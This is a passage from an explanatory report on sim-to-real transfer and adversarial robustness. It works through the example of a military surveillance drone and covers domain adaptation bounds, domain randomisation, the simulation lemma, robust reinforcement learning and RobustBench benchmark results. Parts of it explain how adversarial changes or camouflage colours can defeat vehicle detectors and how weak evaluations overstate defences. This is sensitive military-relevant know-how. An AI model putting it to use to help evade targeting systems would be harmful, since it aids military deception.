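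$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of classifier $h$ on simulated and real pictures. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the two kinds of picture differ, based on how often pairs of available classifiers disagree about them. Each pair has one disagreement rate on simulated pictures and another on real ones, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of simulated and real error rates that any single available classifier achieves.

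Suppose the drone's network is wrong on 2 per cent of simulated pictures, half the divergence is 15 per cent and $\lambda$ is 5 per cent. The bound is then

$$2\% + 15\% + 5\% = 22\%.$$

The proof is short. Suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 2 per cent of simulated pictures and 3 per cent of real ones. The drone's network can be wrong on a real picture only if the joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on at most 4 per cent of simulated pictures, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they can disagree up to 15 percentage points more often on real pictures, or on 19 per cent of them. The network is therefore wrong on at most 3 + 19 = 22 per cent of real pictures.

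The 22 per cent is an upper bound, and the true error could be far lower. The bound is also hard to compute for a real drone. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the divergence is difficult to estimate because it requires a search over every pair of classifiers. Ganin and colleagues use an approximation that is easier to compute, $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate the two domains. If that classifier is right 57.5 per cent of the time, $e$ is 0.425 and half the approximation is 0.15, the value used in the example. If the classifier does no better than chance, the approximation is zero.

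Developers have no comparable way to measure $\lambda$, because that takes labelled real pictures, which they lack, so they have to assume it is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's warning that when this joint error is large, no classifier does well in both domains, so training on the source alone offers no hope of a good result in the target.

### When alignment makes things worse

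Domain-adversarial training lowers the first two terms of the bound, but it can raise the third, $\lambda$, without anyone noticing. Suppose the drone carries a thermal camera. In the simulator it is always night, and a vehicle with a warm engine looks brighter than the ground. The real images come from desert afternoons, when the sand is hotter than the hull and the vehicle looks darker. A network that also uses the sky could tell night from day and interpret brightness accordingly, so $\lambda$ starts near zero. But the sky also distinguishes simulated images from real ones, so gradient reversal pushes the feature extractor to discard it. Brightness remains, because it may well have the same distribution in both sets. The network then learns to label bright objects as vehicles, which works perfectly in simulation but misclassifies every real image.

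Zhao and colleagues used a one-dimensional example to prove that this can happen. Simulated inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly. Adding 1 to every simulated input and subtracting 1 from every real one aligns the two sets perfectly, because both then fill the range from 0 to 1. But class 1 is now the upper half of the simulated set and the lower half of the real set. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100 per cent. The alignment has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, so the bound still holds but no longer limits the error on real inputs.

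Alignment also fails when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Developers might put an armoured vehicle in half of all simulated pictures to give the network enough examples, while only 5 per cent of real pictures contain one. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the network must label the same share of pictures "armoured vehicle" in both. A network that is perfect in simulation therefore applies that label to half of the real pictures, which makes it wrong on at least 45 per cent of all real pictures. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit on error of this kind, which also covers partly aligned features. In this example, their formula guarantees an error of at least about 10 per cent, which is weaker than the 45 per cent found by counting.

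The same team trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition between three image collections in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the target images rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source images kept improving. Someone watching only the source accuracy would have trained for too long. The drone's developers would need at least a few labelled real pictures to know when to stop training, even though the method uses none.

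A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), argues that methods that only align features and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ between the domains. It proposes matching features within each class instead, aligning simulated tanks with real tanks and simulated lorries with real lorries. This is sensible, but without labels for the real pictures, the algorithm has to work out which ones show tanks, and it can get this wrong where the domains differ most.

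### System identification

For the policy that flies the drone, the most direct remedy is to correct the simulator. System identification means fitting the simulator's adjustable settings, written $\xi$, to measurements. The developers fly the real drone and log its state, the command and the next state many times a second. They then feed the same states and commands to the simulator and look for the settings that make its predictions match the log:

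$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \big\| s_{t+1} - f_\xi(s_t, a_t) \big\|^2,$$

where $f_\xi$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. With the fitted settings in place, they train the policy and check the simulator against flights that played no part in the fit.

Motor lag is a simple case. In a common model, thrust completes 63 per cent of a commanded change after a time $\tau$ and 86 per cent after $2\tau$. If the log shows that a motor took 0.05 seconds to complete 63 per cent of a change, the simulated motor should have a $\tau$ of 0.05 seconds.

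Data cannot always separate the effects of different simulator settings. A heavy drone with strong motors and a light drone with weak ones can accelerate identically, so a flight log may reveal the ratio of thrust to weight but neither value alone. If the ratio is right but the two values are wrong, the error does no harm until someone attaches a payload and changes the weight. A fit can also adjust only the settings that the simulator has. If the simulator omits the way air swirls back up near the ground, the fit will change other settings to compensate, and landings will still go wrong.

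System identification helps more with control than with planning, because armed forces can measure their own drone as often as they like but cannot make an enemy driver repeat a manoeuvre.

### Domain randomisation

The alternative is to accept that the settings are uncertain and train on many of them. In domain randomisation, the developers choose a range for each setting, for instance a mass between 1.4 and 1.8 kilograms, a motor lag between 0.03 and 0.08 seconds and a wind of up to 10 metres per second. At the start of every simulated flight the program draws new values from these ranges and keeps them until the flight ends. The training algorithm adjusts the policy as usual, so over many thousands of flights it looks for

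$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big],$$

the highest average score over settings drawn from the distribution $\nu$.

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, friction and forces, from visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds. Visual randomisation also helps the vehicle detector. If the simulated hull appears in hundreds of random colours, the network can't rely on colour and has to use shape.

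*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes the method as regularisation, a general term for techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here, it stops the policy from fitting one particular simulator too closely. A policy may learn an abrupt turn that exploits an error in the simulated aerodynamics, but if the error changes from flight to flight, the trick stops working.

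Wider randomisation ranges can make a policy more cautious. A policy that must work with motor lags of both 0.03 and 0.3 seconds will probably fly slowly, since slow flying works with either. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy behaves cautiously even on a robot that matches the manufacturer's specification, and that implausible combinations of settings can teach the wrong habits. The text advises developers to identify the important dynamics first and randomise only what remains uncertain.

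Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a way to do both at once. The algorithm finds the distribution over simulator settings that makes the transitions logged in real data most probable, rather than a single best value for each setting. The policy then trains on settings drawn from that distribution. One published version, DROID, tunes the simulator to match a single human demonstration. Another, DROPO, fits an average and a spread for the settings, and did better on standard benchmarks than DROID and uniform randomisation.

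Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the fitted distribution converges to the true settings and its spread shrinks to zero, so in the limit the method becomes system identification. The proof assumes that some combination of settings reproduces the real world exactly and that the data is sufficient to identify it. The first assumption fails if the simulator omits ground effect, and the second fails if a drone's log can be used to determine only the ratio of thrust to weight. Noorani and colleagues criticise the field more broadly on similar grounds, because both domain randomisation and domain adaptation typically assume that the gap between simulation and reality is small to begin with.

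### Adaptation during use

A policy doesn't have to compromise between possible settings if it can infer the current ones during the flight. Designers usually make this possible by giving the network a memory, a list of numbers that it carries forward and updates at every step. In training, each simulated flight has its own mass, lag and wind, and a policy earns more reward if it infers these settings from the drone's first responses. On the real drone, the network's parameters stay fixed and only the memory changes.

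Suppose the drone's motors are equally likely at take-off to be at full strength or 20 per cent below it. The drone then climbs more slowly than commanded, which is three times as likely with weak motors as with full-strength ones. After one such observation the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of weak motors, and after three independent ones they are 27 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. A policy that behaves as if it made this calculation will collect more reward, though a trained memory doesn't carry it out explicitly.

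Other methods update the simulator between flights. *EPOpt* (2016) alternates between training a policy on a distribution of simulators and using data from the target system to correct that distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites later work that refines the randomisation with real trials in the same way. Each correction requires real flights, as fine-tuning does, but the data improve the simulator and so can benefit every policy later trained in it.

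Memory is central to the best-known theory of domain randomisation. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) measure a policy by its shortfall, the difference between its real-world score and that of the best possible policy for the real world. A policy that fails everywhere has a large shortfall, even though the gap between its simulated and real scores may be small. They prove that if the simulators are finite in number and distinguishable, the shortfall of the best randomised policy grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the flight's length. The policy loses points while it uses its memory to identify which simulator matches reality, and almost none after that.

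The guarantee is weaker for short flights. Fickinger and colleagues give a tighter version in which the shortfall grows as $M^3 \log(MH)$ for $M$ simulators and $H$ steps. With ten simulators and a constant factor of 1, the bound is about 11,500 points after 10,000 steps, which take just over three minutes at 50 commands a second. A perfect policy can earn only 10,000 points in that time, so the bound guarantees nothing. After a million steps, which take five and a half hours, the bound is about 16,100 points, or 1.6 per cent of the maximum.

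The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the flight, which is the worst possible rate. The assumption fails for a drone that hits a tree while learning that its motors are weak, because it cannot try again as a robot arm can after a miss. The proofs also require the real world to match one of the simulators, and to keep matching the same one throughout. But wind can change in mid-flight, and an enemy driver who notices the drone may deliberately change his behaviour. *Zero-shot Transfer* notes that all known bounds of this kind need a finite set of actions, whereas most robots choose from a continuous range.

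### What small simulator errors can cost

None of these methods produces a perfect simulator, so developers want to know how much the remaining errors matter. The classic answer is the simulation lemma, which compares a fixed policy's score in the simulator with its score in reality.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards are the same in both worlds and the discount is $\gamma$. A perfect flight then scores $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Let $P$ and $\hat{P}$ be the real and simulated probabilities of the next state under the policy. In every state they differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, meaning that they assign any set of outcomes probabilities no more than $\epsilon$ apart. With $V$ and $\hat{V}$ for the expected real and simulated scores from a given state, and $r$ for the reward there,

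$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad \hat{V} = r + \gamma \hat{P}\hat{V},$$

where $PV$ is the average of $V$ over the possible next states. Subtracting the second equation from the first and regrouping gives

$$V - \hat{V} = \gamma\,(P-\hat{P})\,V + \gamma \hat{P}\,(V-\hat{V}).$$

The first part is the damage from one wrong step. At most $\epsilon$ of the probability lands in the wrong place, and no place is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second part is the average of the differences from the next step on. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state, this part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Hence $\Delta \le \gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

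$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a transition error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing even for a simulator that gets 99 per cent of the probability right at every step.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the bound is loose partly because the proof adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step without limit, so that after 100 steps all of it counts as misplaced. In fact, the simulator and reality still share at least 0.99 of their probability after one step, 0.99² after two and about 37 per cent after 100. Accounting for this overlap lowers the bound to about 49.7.

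No proof can lower the bound further without more assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the simulator, the drone follows its vehicle for ever and earns 1 point per step. In reality, it has a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step, after which it earns nothing. Its score falls from 100 to 50.3.

The bound has to cover this case as well as milder ones, so it doesn't predict failure. If the drone loses sight of the vehicle with the same 1 per cent probability but instead finds it again at the next step, missing only one point, its score is about 99. The transition error is identical, but the loss is 1 point instead of almost 50. Most small errors in flight are of this milder kind, since a policy that detects drift will steer the drone back.

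Total variation also ignores distance. If the simulator always places the drone one millimetre to the left of where it really goes, the simulated and real outcomes never match, and the error is the maximum, 1. The lemma then allows a difference of 9,900 points on a 100-point scale, although the two flights would look the same on camera. A small $\epsilon$ also has to hold in every state, including the gusts and near-crashes that developers have seldom measured.

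The guarantee is even weaker for a policy trained in the simulator than for a fixed one. Lobel and Parr show that its shortfall against the best real-world policy can be twice the value error, or 99.5 points here. The lemma guarantees a value error below 5 points only if the simulator is wrong by no more than about 0.05 per cent per step. Hardly any simulator of outdoor flight is likely to be that accurate, so developers have to rely on tests.

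### Average case or worst case

Domain randomisation maximises the average score over simulator settings. Robust reinforcement learning maximises the lowest score,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi \in U}\; J_\xi(\pi),$$

where $U$ is the set of settings that the developers consider possible. The two can prefer different policies. Suppose there are 100 equally likely settings, five of them with violent gusts. A fast policy scores 90 in calm settings and 10 in the gusty ones, where it usually crashes. A cautious policy scores 70 in all of them.

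| Measure | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings | 86 | 70 |
| Average over the worst 50 per cent | 82 | 70 |
| Average over the worst 10 per cent | 50 | 70 |
| Worst single setting | 10 | 70 |

The middle rows use the objective of *EPOpt*, which maximises average performance over the worst few per cent of simulators. Developers choose the percentage, and in this example the preference switches at 20 per cent.

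Averaging is too optimistic when rare settings matter more than their share of simulated flights. The ranges in a simulator are usually convenient guesses rather than forecasts, so violent gusts may occur in 5 per cent of simulated flights but in half the real flights on a winter coast. An enemy who can cause the bad setting will do so every time, as with the rare paint pattern. Averaging can also be too cautious if the developers include conditions that the drone will never meet, as with the wide range of motor lags.

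Worst-case training is too cautious when the set $U$ contains an impossible setting, because that one setting then determines the whole policy. The usual algorithms make this likely because, as *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) explains, they let the worst case change drastically from one time step to the next, as if the drone could double its mass between two commands and then halve it again. The paper limits how quickly the settings can change and reports less conservative policies in simulated robot tasks. George Atia, whose project on robust transfer receives DARPA money, told UCF, his university in Florida, that most methods "either ignore uncertainties or play it too safe".

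A worst-case policy can also be too optimistic, since its guarantee holds only inside $U$. If the developers allowed for winds up to 10 metres per second and the wind reaches 15, the policy could score lower than it ever did in training. Training may also miss the true minimum score inside $U$, just as gradient attacks can miss the worst alteration to a picture.

Developers can average over settings that vary by chance, such as battery voltage and air temperature, and take the worst case over those the enemy changes deliberately, such as jamming and the driver's evasive turns. Someone still has to list what the enemy can do.

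Experiments give robust training only limited support. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust algorithms with ordinary ones under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including altered observations, altered physics and delays. The robust algorithms did better on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so drone developers who pick a method advertised for changes in physics would still have to test it under those changes.

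## Benchmark results for adversarially trained classifiers

Standard image sets allow controlled tests of adversarial training because every team can attack the same images under the same perturbation limit. Most research uses CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network, and for years many of the attacks in published papers were too weak.

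### Masked gradients

A network can defeat a gradient attack without being robust. The detector with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gave an armoured vehicle a score of 0.9, and a change of 0.3 in each measurement could lower that to −0.15. Suppose its developers multiply all three weights by 200. Every decision stays the same, because only the sign of the score counts, but the vehicle's score rises to 180. The usual penalty converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-180})$, which a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the penalty is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method changes nothing. The same change of 0.3 in each measurement would still lower the score from 180 to −30, and an attacker who follows the gradient of the score instead of the penalty finds it at once.

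Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients less useful to attackers. Rounding pixel values before they reach the network does this, because a tiny change then has no effect until it crosses a rounding threshold. Adding random noise does it too, by making each gradient unreliable. Attackers can get around the rounding by treating it as a smooth function when they compute the gradient, and around the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

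According to Talluri's review, Athalye and colleagues catalogued such defences and broke seven that appeared at a leading conference in 2018. Two years later, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled for these tests, combines four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the ordinary penalty, and the other uses differences between the network's scores, rescaled so that multiplying the weights by 200 has no effect. The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients. It recolours random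 squares of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. Users have no settings to tune, so they cannot make a defence look good by running too few steps.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts entry to keep out defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. Developers may start to design defences around AutoAttack, so RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which target one particular defence.

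AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but stronger attacks exist. Talluri cites one by Guo and colleagues that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. He also describes the failure of diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. The defence had looked strong because testers computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried too few random draws.

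### The best scores so far

In July 2026, the leading model on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent against adversarial changes of up to 8 levels (out of 255) in each pixel value. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4 levels, the leading model had a clean accuracy of 78.80 per cent and a robust accuracy of 62.12 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took these figures from RobustBench. On each dataset, the adversarial changes cause the leading model to misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

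Both models use MeanSparse, a step after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This barely affects clean accuracy but weakens the attacker's changes as they pass through the network.

A 2019 model that RobustBench uses as an example in its software instructions scores 59.53 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the record has since risen by nearly 16 points. The newest models in Bunzel's list appeared in 2024, so all of that progress had been made by then.

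Two papers report higher ImageNet scores than the leaderboard's top entry. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54 per cent. If both used the 4-level limit, the best published result is about 9 points above the leaderboard's top score.

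### What 186 robust models lose in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so readers cannot tell how accurate an ordinary network would have been. Bunzel took all 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, across four tracks, and subtracted the clean accuracy of ordinary models from theirs. The ordinary models were the best and the median on public leaderboards, the best available when the robust model came out, and one with the same architecture.

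In the table, the ordinary model is the median leaderboard entry trained without extra data. The robust models are the ten with the highest robust accuracy in each track.

| Track and attack limit | Best robust accuracy (%) | Mean clean accuracy of ten most robust (%) | Clean accuracy of median ordinary model (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel value | 75.28 | 93.65 | 98.70 | 5.05 |
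| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28 | 93.80 | 98.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel value | 44.78 | 74.87 | 90.00 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel value | 62.12 | 77.94 | 82.50 | 4.56 |

The losses therefore run from 4.6 to 15.1 points. Against the best ordinary model they run from 5.7 to 21.2.

Similar drops in accuracy can mean very different relative increases in errors. On CIFAR-10, the median ordinary model misclassifies 13 images in 1,000 and the robust models about 64, almost five times as many. On ImageNet, errors rise by about a quarter, from 175 to about 221 in 1,000.

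CIFAR-100 has by far the largest loss. Much of the difference is probably due to its having only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and many classes that look alike. Training a military detector to distinguish 15 types of vehicle using a few dozen photographs of each is more like training on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

The median is a debatable standard because researchers tend to submit models to leaderboards when the results are good, and the two CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries each. The comparison also mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. Comparing every robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture gives average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the track, but about half of these pairs are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares one popular large network with a smaller relative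 because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the large one. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points, though even these figures come from different training recipes.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a better-controlled comparison, because the same team trained the same three networks with and without adversarial training. The networks reached 80 to 83 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training, and about 10 points less with adversarial training.

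The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the model that comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one and is 4.3 points behind.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share $q$ of all pictures and the ordinary network gets every one of those wrong, which is close to what AutoAttack achieves at these limits. On CIFAR-10 the median ordinary model and the leading robust one are equally accurate overall when

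$$98.7\,(1-q) = 93.6\,(1-q) + 75.28\,q,$$

which gives $q$ of about 6 per cent. The same calculation gives 6 per cent for ImageNet and 25 per cent for CIFAR-100. Even if an enemy painted every vehicle with a working pattern, $q$ could still be small, because most frames from a drone contain no vehicle at all. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, whereas missing a tank and mistaking a barn for one have different consequences.

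### More data and larger networks

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from extra training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues showed in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that a better image generator produces more useful images for adversarial training. Their method achieved the top score at the time.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the penalty on test pictures, which mixes clean and attacked performance:

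$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. $E$ is what remains when $N$ and $D$ are infinite. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The best way to divide computing power between a larger network and more training images depends on image quality. In fits for individual image generators, the best use of a hundredfold increase in computing is to train a network 13 times as large on 7 times as many images if the images are good. With the worst generator, the best split is a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because extra poor images add little.

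Guided by these results, the team trained a network on 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. Another of their networks matched the old record with 70 per cent less computation per picture, a reduction that matters more for a small drone than another point or two of accuracy.

The formula predicts, however, that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent as training is scaled up, even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The 74 per cent network needed a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth as many. The estimate extends a fitted curve far beyond the data and assumes today's methods, so a better algorithm could change it.

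Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. They estimate that people would score about 90 per cent on attacked pictures too, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original class. An attacked horse may no longer look like a horse to people, even though its pixel values lie within 0.031 of the original photograph, far less than the 0.212 that Yang and colleagues found between the closest pictures from different classes. A small pixel distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing, and a benchmark that keeps the old label counts some sensible answers as errors. The test with people was small, so the match between the two 90 per cent figures could partly be luck.

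*Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether synthetic images inflate the scores by being too similar to the test images. A generator trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs can produce images close to the test photographs, which come from the same collection. A generator trained on a few overhead photographs of a missile launcher would have much less information about how the launcher looks from the side.

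Scaling up ordinary training gives some protection against visible changes to images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 mostly ordinary networks on altered ImageNet pictures. The alterations included coloured geometric masks, added objects, noise and changes of artistic style. They were made without access to the network, and there was no limit on how much a picture could be changed. The attack success rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that an alteration turns into mistakes, fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training pictures and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. On the fitted line, the rate is 36 per cent for a network trained on 1.2 million pictures and 23 per cent for one trained on 22 billion.

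Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so part of the apparent effect of data may come from network size. Careful selection of images also seemed to matter. The best network, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent, slightly lower than that of networks trained on about 155 times as many images. This should encourage armed forces that have few images, although even DINOv2's training set is enormous by military standards.

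### Attacks outside the training limits

A network trained against one perturbation set may meet another. Even the two standard CIFAR-10 limits overlap only in part. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5. But that limit allows a change of about 127 levels in a single pixel value. Training against either set leaves many changes in the other uncovered.

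The models that Dai and colleagues tested did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Talluri tested leading models against several kinds of attack and found a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness. A buyer who sees only the average could overestimate the protection. Dai and colleagues have since proposed retraining a network as new attacks appear. A network retrained this way keeps more of its resistance to old attacks, but it has no guaranteed protection against kinds of attack that were not in its training.

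Zimmerli and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with visible patterns. They fine-tuned three networks on ImageNet with semi-transparent geometric masks on half of the training pictures, then tested them on other masks. The protection carried over to new mask structures but not to new colours. Six volunteers scored above 93 per cent at every mask strength, though on an easier task with ten classes. A camouflage painter could exploit the networks' weakness by keeping the pattern and changing the colours. Earlier work cited in the paper showed that shifting hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10 per cent.

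Adversarial training also protects classifiers against random changes within the same small limit as attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven image sets. In most cases, adversarial training protected better against random changes than methods designed for them. Those methods kept more accuracy on unaltered images but protected less well against attacks. Developers concerned about both sensor noise and attacks may therefore need only adversarial training, if they can accept the lost accuracy.

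### Robust networks on new tasks

Developers with few images usually start with a network trained on a large public dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted robust and ordinary ImageNet networks to 12 other classification tasks. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new tasks, including when the team fine-tuned the whole network. The best attack limit for the original training varied by task, so developers would have to try several.

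The result fits the explanation that adversarial training discards features that only weakly predict an image's class. Many of these features may be specific to ImageNet, such as a texture that happens to appear with one class, while object outlines are also useful in other datasets. A network that relies on outlines loses some ImageNet accuracy but has less to unlearn when it is later trained on another dataset.

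Those gains are in clean accuracy, and fine-tuning can remove robustness. Suppose the robust detector with weights (1.5, 0, 0) continues training on unaltered pictures. Using weak clues lowers the penalty again, and the weights drift to (1.5, −0.8, 0.8). The armoured vehicle that measures (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) still scores 0.82, which looks safe. But an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.3 can lower the score by 0.3 × 3.1 = 0.93, which flips the decision, and tests on clean pictures would not reveal this weakness to the developers.

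How much robustness survives depends largely on which layers developers change. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi et al., 2019) found that a new final layer on top of frozen robust features inherits much of their robustness. Retraining the whole network required an extra loss term to keep its features close to the original ones. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua et al., 2024) also found that training only a final layer preserves robustness well. When the study started from a network that had not been adversarially trained, the methods tested that adjust only a small part of the network gave poor robustness, even with adversarial training on the new task.

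For the drone, this favours a robust public network with most of its layers frozen. But frozen features learned from photographs of holidays and pets may not suit a thermal camera, and adapting them means changing the layers that make the network robust. After fine-tuning, the developers would have to measure robust accuracy again on their own images.

### From small photographs to military sensors

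Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels square and shows one of ten things, such as a frog or a lorry. The network must choose one of the ten, even if none fits. A drone's detector has to search a large, mostly empty frame, decide whether it contains a vehicle and mark the vehicle's position. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not measure false alarms on empty ground or errors in position.

A limit set in pixel levels can also represent a different physical change on another sensor. Thermal camera software often spreads the range of temperatures in view across the available brightness levels. If that range is 20 degrees, 8 levels out of 255 correspond to about 0.6 degrees. If a burning vehicle in the frame widens the range to 300 degrees, the same 8 levels correspond to more than 9 degrees. The 8-level limit used to train a network would therefore allow larger temperature changes in some scenes than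 in others.

AutoAttack can inspect the network and set each pixel value in the image file exactly, which a real vehicle crew cannot do. However, a crew could fully repaint its vehicle, a change that AutoAttack's pixel limits rule out. A network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well it would perform against a real crew.

Small test sets add uncertainty. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a robust accuracy of 75 per cent has a margin of error of less than 1 percentage point. With 200 independent test pictures of military vehicles, the margin would be about 6 points. Two hundred consecutive frames from one flight would count as far fewer independent pictures because they are nearly identical.

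## Experiments with learned opponents

Researchers can prepare the drone for a driver who reacts to it by training a second agent to play the driver. They can then test the drone's policy by training another agent to beat it.

### An adversary that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned opponent to prepare simulated robots for errors in the simulator. They treat a wrong setting as an extra force on the robot. Suppose the drone has mass $m$ and thrust $F$, so that its upward acceleration $a$ follows from $ma = F - mg$, where $g$ is gravity. If someone attaches a payload of mass $\Delta m$, the equation becomes

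$$ma = F - mg - \Delta m\,(g + a).$$

The last term is a downward push. A 0.2-kilogram payload adds about 2 newtons in a hover and 3 newtons when the drone accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared. A policy that copes with any push of up to 3 newtons can therefore carry the payload, even if the simulator did not include payloads. Coping with pushes does not help the policy handle a camera that reports the wrong position for the vehicle.

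Pinto and colleagues call the agent that performs the task the protagonist and the one that pushes it the adversary. With policies $\pi_p$ and $\pi_a$, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi_p}\;\min_{\pi_a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the protagonist's action and $b_t$ the adversary's force. The game is zero-sum, meaning that every point the protagonist gains is a point the adversary loses. The two agents take turns to learn:

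1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary, run a batch of simulated trials and adjust the protagonist to raise its reward. Repeat for a set number of updates.
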